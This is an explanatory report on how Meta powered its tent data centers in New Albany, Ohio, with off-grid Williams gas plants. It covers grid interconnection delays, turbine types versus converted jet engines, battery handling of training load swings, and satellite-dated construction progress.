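PJM expects data center demand in its region to grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, according to *Planning*, a chapter of its annual report. The region's record peak demand, set in 2006, was 165 gigawatts. Yet PJM has no queue of its own for large users. It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains. Since 2026, PJM has asked for firm evidence, such as a signed contract, before counting a project in its near-term forecasts.

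FERC has been pushing PJM to create clearer rules. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service for customers located beside a power plant, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). On June 18, 2026, it told PJM to justify or fix its rules for large users generally because, in FERC's preliminary view, the rules lacked an adequate application and study process. In that order FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as 50 megawatts or more at a single site, which is about a quarter of what either Socrates plant could supply.

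PJM planned to ask new large users to bring their own new power supply or risk being the first to lose power when the grid was under strain. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). John Miller, who works for an association of corporate energy buyers, thinks this "mega queue" would slow connections (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). His objection is worth taking seriously because he speaks for companies that want power quickly, though these companies also have an interest in lighter rules.

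All of this came too late for Meta, which had both plants under construction by September 2025. Even after a one-year study, any lines needed would still have to be built.

### What did Meta agree with Williams?

Williams builds and runs both plants through a subsidiary called Will-Power OH. The plants have no connection to the public grid and send all their electricity to Meta's data center next door. Meta's other buildings on the campus still use the grid. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, citing a Williams earnings call from November 2025, reports that Meta can extend its ten-year agreement with Williams.

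This arrangement avoids the two slowest parts of a normal connection. Meta doesn't need AEP Ohio to find spare capacity for the tents, and Williams doesn't need PJM to study the effect of a new power plant on the regional grid. Both plants still needed approval from the state siting board, which approved Socrates South in June 2025 and Socrates North in September. Williams began building each plant in the month it was approved and aimed to finish both in the third quarter of 2026, about 15 months after work began on the first.

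The disadvantage is that an isolated plant has no backup from the public grid, where hundreds of other power stations can make up for one that breaks down. Williams has to keep spare machines and batteries on site instead, which is one reason each plant's 30 generators can produce up to 258 megawatts although the plant is rated at 200.

AEP Ohio had also turned to on-site power because it didn't have enough power lines. It proposed fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, for Amazon Web Services and the data center company Cologix in central Ohio. Amazon's contract was for six years and Cologix's was for 15. AEP Ohio called the arrangement a "bridge solution" until it could build out the grid.

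Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to the grid eventually, after the Williams agreement expires. It infers this because the rest of the campus is already connected, but the agreement may not require the connection. If the agreement's ten-year first term runs from the start of operation, it will end around 2036. AEP should have finished its new lines by then, if its estimate of 7 to 10 years was right. Meta could then switch to the grid, extend the agreement, or combine the two.

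Using both would subject the plants to another AEP Ohio rule. A customer that counts its own generation against its grid demand must have equipment that can instantly cut its use by at least as much as the generators produce. Otherwise, a failure at a 200-megawatt plant could suddenly put 200 megawatts of extra demand on lines that AEP Ohio hadn't sized for it.

Companies often call on-site gas a bridge to the grid, but Latitude Media's *Hyperscalers say gas is a bridge* points out that none of them gives an end date. Meta has an option to extend its use of on-site gas, so its end date isn't fixed either.

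### Why didn't nuclear power solve the problem?

Meta also signed nuclear deals in 2025 and 2026 for much more capacity than the two gas plants have. Cleanview lists these deals as part of the power strategy for Prometheus, but they serve a different purpose from the gas plants.

| Supplier | Deal | Size | Timing | How the power travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Socrates plants | 10 years, with option to extend | 400 MW | Target of third quarter 2026 | Directly to the tents |
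| Constellation, Clinton plant in Illinois | June 2025, for 20 years | Not listed | Existing plant | Public grid |
| Vistra, plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | January 2026 | 2,100 MW | Existing plants | Public grid |
| Oklo, Pike County, Ohio | January 2026 | 1,200 MW | New plant, perhaps around 2030 | Presumably the public grid |
| TerraPower | January 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

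The Constellation deal is a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output. The plant sends its electricity into the grid as before, and the buyer takes electricity from the grid where its buildings are. Such a contract can help keep a reactor open or pay for a new one, and the buyer can count the output towards its clean energy goals. But it doesn't include a power line from Illinois to New Albany. Meta's problem was delivery, and it would still have needed AEP Ohio to bring another 400 megawatts to the tents.

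Oklo's plant would be in southern Ohio, much closer to New Albany than Clinton is, but still too far for a simple private line. It also can't power the computing that Meta wanted in 2026. The nuclear deals could become more useful to the tents in the 2030s if Meta connects the tents to the grid.

### How many other companies are doing this?

Many companies have announced plans like Meta's, but few have built anything. In mid-2026, Thomas found 59 American projects totaling roughly 90 gigawatts. Of that capacity, 2.2% was running, 1.2% was under construction, another 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had only been announced or was in early planning. The study's February version had found 46 projects totaling 56 gigawatts.

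Meta and another developer, EdgeConneX, were building 736 megawatts of this capacity within a few miles of each other in New Albany, Ohio. That was about two-thirds of the total Thomas counted as under construction nationwide. Measured by capacity under construction, Meta is well ahead of most companies with similar plans.

Two other firms have published totals that look very different:

| | Cleanview, mid-2026 | BloombergNEF, March 2026 | Enverus, August 2026 |
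|---|---|---|---|
| Area | United States | World | United States |
| Power source | Any | Gas only | Any, but mostly gas |
| What it measures | Announced generating capacity | Planned generating capacity | Data center demand that on-site plants will serve in 2026–2030 |
| Number of projects | 59 | 115 | Not given |
| Total | About 90 GW | About 114 GW | 22.5 GW |
| Already running | About 2 GW | 2 GW | Not given |

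BloombergNEF's total is larger partly because it covers the whole world, but almost 90% of its projects are in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). That would be about 100 American projects, compared with Cleanview's 59, so the two firms must also differ in what they count as a project. BloombergNEF also found 7.5 gigawatts under construction, about seven times Cleanview's figure. Some of that gap may be because Cleanview checks satellite images for work on the power plants themselves, while BloombergNEF relies on permits, news reports and company announcements.

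Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts the demand that developers' generators will serve (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*), whereas Cleanview counts the generating capacity that developers have announced. Developers install more generators than they need in case some fail, so Enverus expects 25.5 gigawatts of industrial demand, including the data centers, to require 31.6 gigawatts of generation. At that ratio, the data centers alone would need about 28 gigawatts, less than a third of Cleanview's total. If both firms are right, developers will cancel most of the announced capacity or finish it after 2030.

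Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027. The high figure assumes every project with a signed tenant finishes on schedule. Only about 1 gigawatt was under construction in mid-2026, so to reach 13, developers would have to start and finish almost 10 more in 18 months. Enverus estimates that even the quicker kinds of equipment take 18 to 24 months, so the low end of Thomas's range seems much more likely. BloombergNEF's higher figure for capacity under construction makes the high end more plausible, but still unlikely.

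Some projects are already in trouble. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America's Texas project stalled because the company had no tenant and so couldn't raise the money. Satellite images showed no noticeable construction there for months. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant meant to serve OpenAI and Oracle. But Vantage Data Centers has run a Virginia site entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, and plans to join the grid later.

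Thomas's mid-2026 study appears to be the latest detailed count of announced projects, but the announcements have continued. On December 2, 2026, Williams (2026) announced Project Argo, a 2.5-gigawatt plant in Texas for an unnamed large technology company. Argo is more than six times the size of the two Socrates plants together and brings Williams's power projects to over 5 gigawatts. The site may already be on Thomas's list under another name, so it may not add to the total.

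Argo will also take longer than Socrates. Williams expects the first power in late 2028 and the last phase in 2030, when a 20-year contract term begins. The customer has committed to gas until about 2050, so it isn't treating gas as a short-term measure.

### Could Meta have avoided gas?

The best counterexample is Google's planned 850-megawatt data center in West Texas, described in Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* (February 2026). The site is beside solar and wind farms owned by the energy company AES, which had already spent years getting its grid connection. A recent change to Texas's rules lets a neighboring data center share that connection instead of joining the queue for large users. Cleanview estimates that this route will take Google 18 months, compared with more than five years by the normal one.

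Google's plan shows that a company can get around the queue without building a gas plant, but Cleanview's word "proving" was too strong in February 2026, because the wind farm wasn't due to start until August 2027. Cleanview also describes the site as "powered almost entirely" by the renewables next door, but 600 megawatts of solar and 945 of wind seem too little for that. If the solar panels average a quarter of their rated output and the wind turbines two-fifths, both reasonable guesses for West Texas, together they would produce about 530 megawatts. That is a little over 60% of what the data center would use at full power, and the rest would have to come from the grid.

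Google may be turning to gas as well. Its partner Crusoe applied in January 2026 for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at another Texas campus, Goodnight, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture*. A Google representative confirmed the partnership, but Google hadn't agreed to buy the gas power when Latitude Media reported on the project.

In New Albany, Meta couldn't easily have copied the AES plan, which would have required a large power project nearby with a spare grid connection, and rules that let a data center share it. FERC didn't order PJM to write clear rules for this until December 2025. Meta could have looked for such a site in Texas, but it wanted the new chips close to the ones it already had in Ohio. Because it chose New Albany and wanted the power by 2026, it had few alternatives to gas.

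Another way to connect sooner is to use less power when demand is highest. Utilities build their lines for those few hours a year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. If a data center agrees to cut back or run on batteries during those hours, the utility may be able to connect it before finishing the upgrades. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, the electrical engineer Shalin Savalia (2026) argues that customers who are ready to do this will get power faster under FERC's new approach. Savalia wrote this in July 2026, before FERC had approved any new rules for PJM.

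Meta can be flexible about when it uses power because it can pause a training run and resume from a checkpoint. Patel and colleagues thought there might be hot-day shutdowns at the early tents, which would have worked in much the same way. But AEP Ohio doesn't list a faster route for flexible customers in its guide, and because of its minimum charges, a data center saves little by using less power than it contracted for.

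Flexibility also works better for short peaks than for a lasting shortage. Batteries can power a data center through a hot afternoon, but they have to be recharged from lines with spare capacity. A PJM manager told a FERC conference in October 2026 that data centers' nearly constant use also makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and fall, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). A promise to cut back only on summer afternoons wouldn't help in those seasons. Flexible use might have brought Meta some extra grid power in New Albany before the new lines were ready, but it's much less likely that it could have supplied all 400 megawatts by 2026.

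## Are the generators really jet engines?

No, each Socrates plant has 15 gas turbines and 15 piston engines, none of which derives from an aircraft engine. The turbines work on the same principle as a jet engine, but so do the ones in ordinary gas power stations. Other data center companies have bought converted aircraft engines, and xAI has installed eight in Mississippi, but Tom's Hardware wrongly attributed the practice to Meta.

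### How does a gas turbine work?

A gas turbine turns heat into rotation in five steps:

1. The compressor, a row of spinning bladed wheels, draws in outside air and squeezes it to perhaps 15 to 30 times its normal pressure.
2. In the combustor, burners mix natural gas with the air and burn it. The temperature rises to well over 1,000°C.
3. The hot gas expands through the turbine, a second row of bladed wheels, and makes them spin.
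4. The spinning wheels turn a shaft. More than half of their power goes straight back to the compressor, and the rest is left over for useful work.
5. The shaft turns a generator, often through a gearbox because the turbine spins too fast. Magnets in the generator sweep past coils of wire and push a current through them.

The largest turbine at Socrates is the Titan 250, made by Solar Turbines, a San Diego company that Caterpillar owns. According to the company's product page, *Titan 250*, it produces 23.1 megawatts and blows out about 246 metric tons of exhaust an hour at 465°C. It uses 9,260 kilojoules of fuel to make one kilowatt-hour (3,600 kilojoules) of electricity, so its efficiency is about 39%. The remaining 36 megawatts of the fuel's energy leave as heat, mostly through the exhaust.

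An airliner's engine has the same core, made up of a compressor, combustor and turbine. On the ground, the core's leftover power turns a generator, whereas on a plane it drives a large fan at the front, which pushes air backwards and provides most of the thrust.

To convert an aircraft engine, mechanics remove the fan and outer casing and adapt the combustor to burn natural gas or diesel (Kitson, 2026, *US tech giants are using engines from decommissioned military aircraft*). They also fit a power turbine, an extra set of wheels. Gas leaving the core spins these wheels, which drive the generator. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* lists new mountings and control systems as further changes. The finished machine burns different fuel, produces no useful thrust and couldn't go back on a plane without a rebuild.

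### Aeroderivative and industrial turbines

Aeroderivative turbines use an aircraft engine's core or a design based on one, and many are entirely new. GE Vernova, the power equipment company that split from General Electric, bases its LM6000 turbine on the design of the CF6-80C2, an engine used on the Boeing 747. It has sold more than 1,500 of them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *退役飞机发动机，被马斯克“返聘”了* (2026). The Missouri company ProEnergy buys used CF6-80C2 cores and overhauls them, so its aeroderivative turbines, unlike the LM6000, contain parts that have flown.

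Industrial turbines are designed for the ground from the start, so they don't have to be light and can have thicker casings and sturdier parts. The largest produce hundreds of megawatts and stay in one place for decades. Those at Socrates are much smaller, and in some ways they are more like aeroderivatives than like the largest industrial turbines. The figures below are typical for a turbine that runs alone, without a steam turbine to use its exhaust heat.

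| | Aeroderivative | Small industrial, as at Socrates | Large industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 to 60 MW | 5 to 40 MW | 100 to 500 MW or more |
| Time from start to full output | 5 to 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Efficiency | 38% to 42% | 33% to 40% | 38% to 44% |
| Major maintenance | Swap the core and repair it in a workshop | Usually the same | Take the machine apart on site, over several weeks |

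Aeroderivatives are best at starting quickly and often. ProEnergy's machine starts in five minutes, according to 凤凰网, which is useful to a utility that needs extra power for a few hours on a hot evening. A data center uses power day and night, so a fast start matters mainly after a breakdown. Aeroderivatives also produce more power per machine. Williams would need two or three of Solar's turbines to match one LM6000, but using several smaller turbines can be an advantage for an isolated plant because each failure removes less power.

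### What did Williams install?

The state permit documents list the same equipment for both plants, according to Cleanview. The outputs per machine are Cleanview's totals for each type divided by the number of machines of that type.

| Machine | Number per plant | Output each | Total | From an aircraft engine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 250 turbine | 3 | 22 MW | 67 MW | No |
| Solar PGM 130 turbine | 9 | 16 MW | 140 MW | No |
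| Siemens Energy SGT-400 turbine | 3 | 13 MW | 39 MW | No |
| Caterpillar 3520 piston engine | 15 | 2 MW | 30 MW | No |
| All machines | 30 | | 276 MW | |

Solar Turbines' own account of the Titan 250 is the clearest evidence that it was not derived from an aircraft engine. The company introduced the model in 2009 and traces its technology to "other Solar Turbines models". The cover of the *Titan 250 Turbomachinery Package Specification* lists the turbine's uses as oil and gas and power generation. The turbine's main connection to aviation is that Solar began as an aircraft manufacturer in the 1920s.

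The PGM 130 is a Titan 130, a smaller industrial turbine, packaged for transport by truck. Solar Turbines' *Flexible Power Generation Solutions for Utilities* says the company designed its power generation modules to be easy to transport and to need little groundwork, which shortens installation. The Reporting Project's *Williams energy company offers details of power plant* reports that Williams called the same nine machines Titan 130s at a public meeting in March 2025.

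Siemens Energy sells both aeroderivative and industrial turbines, and marks the aeroderivative ones with an A. The SGT-A35 descends from a Rolls-Royce engine that powered airliners, while the SGT-400 is an industrial turbine. The Caterpillar 3520 is a 20-cylinder piston engine, not a turbine. It works like a very large car engine and runs on natural gas.

So the phrase "jet engines" is wrong for all 60 machines. Even as loose shorthand for gas turbines, it would apply to almost any gas power station and wouldn't describe anything unusual about Meta. The lists cover only New Albany, so Meta's other tent sites could have aircraft engines, but neither Thomas nor Tom's Hardware gave any evidence that they do.

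Williams's March 2025 list for Socrates North also included eight small diesel generators, which Cleanview's count of 30 leaves out. Williams may want them to restart the plant after a complete shutdown, when there is no grid to power the pumps, controls and starter motors. Each produces a few hundred kilowatts, so they couldn't keep even one tent running.

### Why do the capacity figures differ?

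Cleanview gives three figures for each plant. Its totals by type add up to 276 megawatts, but it also reports that the plant can produce up to 258 "at design atmospheric conditions" and has a rating of 200.

Cleanview doesn't explain the drop from 276 to 258 megawatts, but it is probably due mostly to the weather. Warm air is thinner, so the compressor takes in less of it with each turn and the turbine produces less power. A gas turbine typically loses 0.5% to 1% of its output for each degree Celsius above the standard test temperature of 15°C. The loss of 18 megawatts is about 7%, which would fit a day of 22 to 29°C. Some of the difference could also be electricity that the plant uses itself.

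Williams has promised its customer 200 megawatts from each plant. Its public leaflet, *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025), lists a "committed generation capacity" of 400 megawatts for the two plants together. The remaining 58 megawatts at each plant are there to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project*, which draws on an air permit application, lists higher capacities of 17 megawatts for each Titan 130, 16 for each SGT-400 and 2.5 for each piston engine. Its total is 284.5 megawatts, but it includes only two Titan 250s. The unit numbers skip from P024 to P026, so the missing P025 is probably the third Titan 250, which would bring the total to about 308 megawatts.

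Different weather assumptions could explain much of the gap between the turbine figures, but they can't easily explain the gap for the piston engines, which lose little power in ordinary summer heat. Caterpillar sells versions of the 3520 with different outputs, and one of the two lists may have the wrong version. Cleanview's lower figures are safer for estimating Meta's spare capacity.

### Why use so many small machines?

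In S&P Global's *Williams to use modular gas units in early data center power projects* (2026), Jaclyn Presnal, who runs Williams's power business for data centers, gave speed and reliability as the two main reasons for using modular units. Customers want full power between 99.9% of the time, which allows nearly nine hours a year without it, and 99.999%, which allows about five minutes. Presnal argued that a single large plant couldn't be this reliable without a grid connection, because one fault could cut off all the power.

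Large gas plants are usually combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust from a gas turbine to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. They get far more electricity from the same fuel but take longer to build. Presnal expected Williams to eventually need combined-cycle plants for its largest customers, and said the company was also looking at ways to recover exhaust heat from small turbines.

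Small machines let Williams add power in stages. Satellite images of Socrates South showed nine apparently finished turbines in early April 2026 and 11 in mid-May, when seven of the piston engines also seemed to be in place. A developer can test the first machines while crews install the others, whereas a single 200-megawatt turbine couldn't run until all of it was ready.

Small turbines may also have been easier to buy in 2025, but that advantage has shrunk. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) quotes a Wood Mackenzie analyst who told Reuters in November 2026 that new gas turbines in the United States now take about six years to arrive. A used-equipment dealer told Reuters that even a new 14.5-megawatt Solar turbine would take five years. Williams had many of its turbines on site within a year of starting work, so it must have secured them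 before the wait grew so long. Its mix of three turbine models from two manufacturers suggests it took what was available, though Williams hasn't explained the choice.

The spare machines also serve as backup in place of the public grid. The table shows how much capacity remains when the largest machines fail. The middle column starts from Cleanview's full 276 megawatts, and the right-hand column scales down every machine by the same proportion so that the plant starts from 258 megawatts.

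| Machines out of action | Output from 276 MW | Output from 258 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 276 MW | 258 MW |
| One Titan 250 | 254 MW | 237 MW |
| Two Titan 250s | 231 MW | 216 MW |
| Three Titan 250s | 209 MW | 195 MW |
| Three Titan 250s and one PGM 130 | 193 MW | 181 MW |

At design conditions, the plant can lose up to two of its largest machines and still deliver 200 megawatts. When it can produce its full 276 megawatts, it can lose three. If Williams had used a single 200-megawatt turbine instead, it would have needed a second one as backup, which is 100% spare capacity rather than 29%.

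Whether this is enough for Presnal's customers depends partly on how often the machines are out of action. Suppose each is out 3% of the time, and breakdowns happen independently. Starting from 258 megawatts, the plant would fall below 200 about 0.08% of the time, or seven hours a year, and just meet the 99.9% target. If each machine is out 5% of the time, the plant would fall short for about 47 hours a year. Williams can reduce this time by scheduling maintenance for cool weather or for when Meta needs less power. It has also reserved space at each plant for a mobile turbine to use during outages. But limiting shortfalls to five minutes a year would be very hard with this equipment alone.

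The calculation also leaves out faults that stop every machine at once, most obviously a loss of gas. Presnal said a roughly 20-mile pipeline will connect Socrates to two interstate pipelines, so the plants should survive a problem at either supplier. A break in the shared connecting line would be worse, and the spare turbines wouldn't help because they need the same gas.

### Why does AI training strain a power plant?

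The chips in a training run all calculate at nearly full power, then pause to exchange results, in a cycle that can take a few seconds or less. Each chip uses less power during the exchange, and because they all pause together, the whole site's demand drops. Saving a checkpoint can cause a longer dip, and a crash can cut most of the demand at once. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 chips, its engineers saw power demand swing suddenly by tens of megawatts.

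The swings could be much larger at Socrates. Epoch AI estimates that the computers in six tents use about 156 megawatts. If they all worked on one job and their use halved during an exchange, demand would fall by 78 megawatts. That is 39% of the rating of one Socrates plant, but a negligible share of demand on PJM's regional grid, about 0.05% of its record peak.

When demand drops, the turbines briefly keep driving their shafts just as hard, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. Suppose the plant's rotating parts hold 774 megajoules, the energy it generates in three seconds at 258 megawatts, which is a reasonable value for machines like these. A surplus of 78 megawatts would add 78 megajoules in one second, or about 10%. Energy rises with the square of the speed, so the machines would speed up by about 5%, and the frequency of the current would climb from 60 hertz to about 63. Generators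 normally disconnect themselves before that point to avoid damage. If the turbines' controls couldn't cut the fuel quickly enough, a routine pause in training could black out the tents.

Smaller swings cause problems more slowly. In slides from a technical workshop, Caterpillar lists four: poor power quality, twisting and vibration in the shafts, higher emissions, and wear on components. Each twist does little harm, but repeated twisting can break a shaft, much as bending a paper clip back and forth can break it. Caterpillar recommends batteries as the main remedy.

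A battery's electronics can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. The battery absorbs surplus energy when the chips pause and returns it when they start again. The load on the turbines then stays close to the average demand, which changes slowly.

Cleanview counted 45 battery containers at each Socrates plant in satellite images. It estimates that the batteries at each plant can supply 86.4 megawatts, assuming they are Tesla's Megapack 2XL, the model at Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio. That is 1.92 megawatts per container, which matches the version that runs for two hours at full power. Tesla has also sold a four-hour version with about half the output, and 45 of those would supply only about 44 megawatts.

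Other Williams plants in the same county make the higher figure more believable:

| Plant | Gas generation | Batteries | Batteries as a share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Socrates plant | 200 MW | 86 MW (estimate) | 43% |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW | 116 MW | 46% |
| Neo, planned | 500 MW | 260 MW | 52% |

The batteries at Socrates the Younger are meant to handle changes in demand and unplanned outages, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026). The figures for Neo come from Williams' *Pre-Application Notification Letter* (2026). If Williams uses roughly the same proportions everywhere, 86 megawatts is about right for Socrates, and 44 is too low.

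The 86 megawatts of batteries are just enough to absorb the 78-megawatt swing in the example. They couldn't absorb a crash that cut the computers' power use from 156 megawatts to 30, so the plant would have to reduce its output within seconds, or Meta would have to keep the chips busy with pointless calculations while the turbines slowed down. Caterpillar recommends one megawatt of battery per megawatt, but it's unclear from the slide whether the second figure is the size of the swing or the output of the turbines. Socrates has roughly enough batteries for the swing, but if the ratio refers to turbine output, each plant has less than half of what Caterpillar advises.

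The piston engines can take over from the batteries when a change in demand lasts longer than a few seconds. Williams listed them as "Fast Response" models, and Caterpillar's *Fast, Flexible Power* describes a close relative, the G3520H, as able to start and take on load quickly. The operator can switch on one two-megawatt engine at a time to follow demand while the large turbines run steadily. But all 15 engines together produce only about 30 megawatts, so they can't replace the batteries during a large swing.

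Presnal said that Williams also uses the batteries to keep power flowing when a generator stops. If a Titan 250 fails, they can supply its 22 megawatts while the other generators increase their output. Two-hour batteries would hold about 173 megawatt-hours, enough to cover that turbine for nearly eight hours. This use conflicts somewhat with absorbing surplus power, which requires spare capacity. The operator has to keep the batteries partly charged, even though they would need to be nearly full to cover a long outage.

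### Who does use aircraft engines?

xAI does. The New York Times reported on November 3, 2026, that it had installed eight converted aircraft turbines in Mississippi, citing state permits and satellite images. They power its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, just across the state line, according to Сизов (2026), in *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни*. ProEnergy supplied them. At about 48 megawatts each, they can produce some 384 megawatts, nearly as much as Meta has contracted for from both Socrates plants. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* covered the story the same day, and this time the phrase in the headline was accurate.

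To build the machine, which it calls the PE6000, ProEnergy takes apart a CF6-80C2 core and cleans and inspects its thousands of parts, according to the blog technology24foryou (2025). It then adds new parts for generating power. *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that ProEnergy developed the design with a European utility, and that by 2023 one of its turbines had run for 750 hours at a plant in Houston. That is about a month of continuous running, so the technology had worked before AI companies wanted it, but it is little evidence of how the turbines will hold up through years of constant use.

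FTAI Aviation, which repairs and leases aircraft engines, is making a smaller turbine called the Mod-1 from the core of the CFM56, the engine on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. In FTAI's tests, the Mod-1 produced 23 megawatts continuously and 25 at its peak. That is almost exactly the output of a Titan 250, a different kind of turbine.

| Buyer | Supplier and engine | Number | Approximate output | Status |
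|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Mississippi | ProEnergy, CF6-80C2 | 8 | 384 MW | Installed by November 2026 |
| Crusoe, US sites | ProEnergy, type not confirmed | 13 | 650 MW | Ordered in April 2026 |
| Two unnamed data center projects | ProEnergy, CF6-80C2 | At least 21 | 1,000 MW | Sold by October 2025 |
| Customers in the US and Canada | FTAI, CFM56 | More than 100 | 2,300 MW | Delivery in 2027 and 2028 |

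The figure for the two unnamed projects comes from Oil and Gas Watch's *Company retools old jet aircraft engines to generate power from natural gas* (2026). Those 21 turbines may include xAI's eight, so adding up the rows could count some machines twice. Most of the capacity isn't running yet, but the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in January 2026 that data centers in Texas had recently installed 48-megawatt converted engines.

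Many headlines said that data centers were buying old jet engines, but Bot Mutiny points out that Reuters described Crusoe's turbines only as based on GE engines. Decrypt, another news site, warned readers not to assume that the turbines came from retired planes. That caution is fair, but the turbines seem likely to contain used cores, because Crusoe's 13 machines average 50 megawatts, the gross output of a PE6000, which ProEnergy makes from used cores.

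The main attraction of converted aircraft engines is speed. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy told the Times that they could get a data center running within 24 months. Yet Williams planned to finish Socrates South in about 15 months without any aircraft engines. Converted engines are useful to a developer who can't get a new turbine in time, and Williams didn't have that problem.

### Are any of them military engines?

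Meta's generators are probably not jet engines, or at least nobody has identified one that is. Kitson makes the claim in a headline and names Google, Meta and Apple as companies turning to aircraft "boneyards", the desert sites where retired planes are stored, but gives no example for any of the three. The only user the article identifies is xAI, which uses a type of engine that comes mainly from airliners.

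Kitson says retired aircraft at one base in Tucson, Arizona, could theoretically produce 40,000 megawatts of power. That matches an estimate in EIA's *Air power* (2026), which added up the capacity of the engines on about 4,000 military aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base. Turbofans, the kind on most large jets, made up about 32,000 megawatts of the total. The EIA assumed that every plane still had its engines and that nobody had stripped them for parts. It described the total as theoretical capacity and didn't report that anyone had used the engines to generate power or assess whether deployment was feasible.

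Much of that capacity would be hard to use. The planes retired more than a decade ago on average, the condition of their engines is unclear, and the military may still need some of them. The smaller engines would also add little power. The EIA counted 65 retired MH-60 Seahawk helicopters, whose 130 engines would together produce 156 megawatts, less than one Socrates plant.

However, one source, Power Magazine's sponsored article *An American Thermal Revival*, states that ProEnergy reuses engines from both military and commercial planes. This is technically possible because some military aircraft have engines from the same families. The Air Force's C-5M transport uses a version of the CF6-80C2, and many of its KC-135 tankers use a version of the CFM56. But the article doesn't name a military plane or a data center that received its engine.

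Converters also have plenty of civilian engines to choose from. ProEnergy expects airlines to retire about 1,000 CF6-80C2s over the next decade, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies put retirements of all commercial aircraft engines at about 1,600 a year, according to Human Progress' *How Jet Engines Are Powering Data Centers*. If converters took a third of those 1,600 engines and got 25 megawatts from each, they could add about 13 gigawatts a year without using engines from the Air Force's planes. But they would have to compete with airlines and repair shops for the engines. Pope describes how AerFin, a British company, bought three CFM56s to take apart and found enough good parts to put one back into service.

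## How long did the tents take to start working?

The first tents took more than a year to start working. Meta started building them in New Albany in the spring of 2025, and they weren't running until the summer of 2026, although the company can put up the shell of a tent in about three months.

A claim about how long a tent takes can refer to three different periods:

- **The shell:** from the first work on the ground until the roof is on.
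- **The fit-out:** from then until crews have installed and tested the electrical equipment, cooling and servers.
- **The whole job:** from the first work on the ground until the servers run, including any wait for electricity.

### What happened in New Albany?

Epoch AI has identified 18 tents in New Albany, compared with five in the June 2026 reports. Six are in the south, next to the Socrates South plant, and 12 are in the north. The table combines Epoch AI's observations of both groups and their power plants.

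| Date | Southern tents (6) | Northern tents (12) | Gas plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2025 | | Land clearing begins for the first five | |
| October 14, 2025 | | One has a roof | Outlines of the future turbines at both plants |
| January 18, 2026 | Five have power or cooling equipment beside them, only partly installed | The first five have roofs | Seven turbines at Socrates South |
| March 12, 2026 | | Work has begun on more tents | Ten turbines at Socrates South, with batteries nearby |
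| May 18, 2026 | Five look structurally complete, but aren't running | Ten have roofs | Socrates South still under construction |
| August 31, 2026 | Four are running | All 12 look complete, but none is running | About 139 megawatts of turbines running at Socrates South |
| September 8, 2026 | | | All turbines in place at Socrates North, but none running |

The first northern shells took longer than three months. One tent had a roof about four and a half months after land clearing began, and all five had roofs after seven and a half. These times are upper limits, since a roof could have gone on weeks before a satellite photographed it.

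Meta built the next group faster. Epoch AI first recorded work on it on March 12, nearly eight weeks after its previous image, from January. In an image from May 5, Cleanview counted 11 northern tents, ten of which appeared complete. Five of those ten must have belonged to the new group. If Meta started them after the January image, their shells took at most three and a half months. This is the best support for the "three months" in the headline, though the images don't show when Meta prepared the ground.

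The fit-out is harder to date. At the southern tents, crews were already installing equipment outside in mid-January and were still working in mid-May. Four of the tents were running by the end of August. So the fit-out took between four months and a little over seven, unless crews had started well before January or the tents were ready earlier but had no power.

Even in August, most of Prometheus's computing was outside the tents. The four working tents accounted for 103 of the site's 471 megawatts of IT power, or 22%. Epoch AI also measures computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. By that measure, the four tents added 117,000 to the 419,000 already running in ordinary and leased buildings, some of which Meta or its landlords had begun years earlier.

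### How can anyone outside Meta tell?

Epoch AI looks for signs that a building has gone from construction to use. It judged that one of Meta's ordinary halls was running in October 2025 because little construction work was left and cars filled the main parking lot. For five other buildings in January 2026, the signs were paved ground, a full set of equipment outside and few construction machines. At the gas plants, it counts exhaust stacks, since each turbine has its own and they are visible from above.

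Turbine counts made from images can differ. Epoch AI counted ten turbines in place at Socrates South on March 12. Cleanview saw 15 in an image taken on April 7, but thought only nine looked complete. Both counts can be right, because a turbine can have its chimney before crews finish connecting it.

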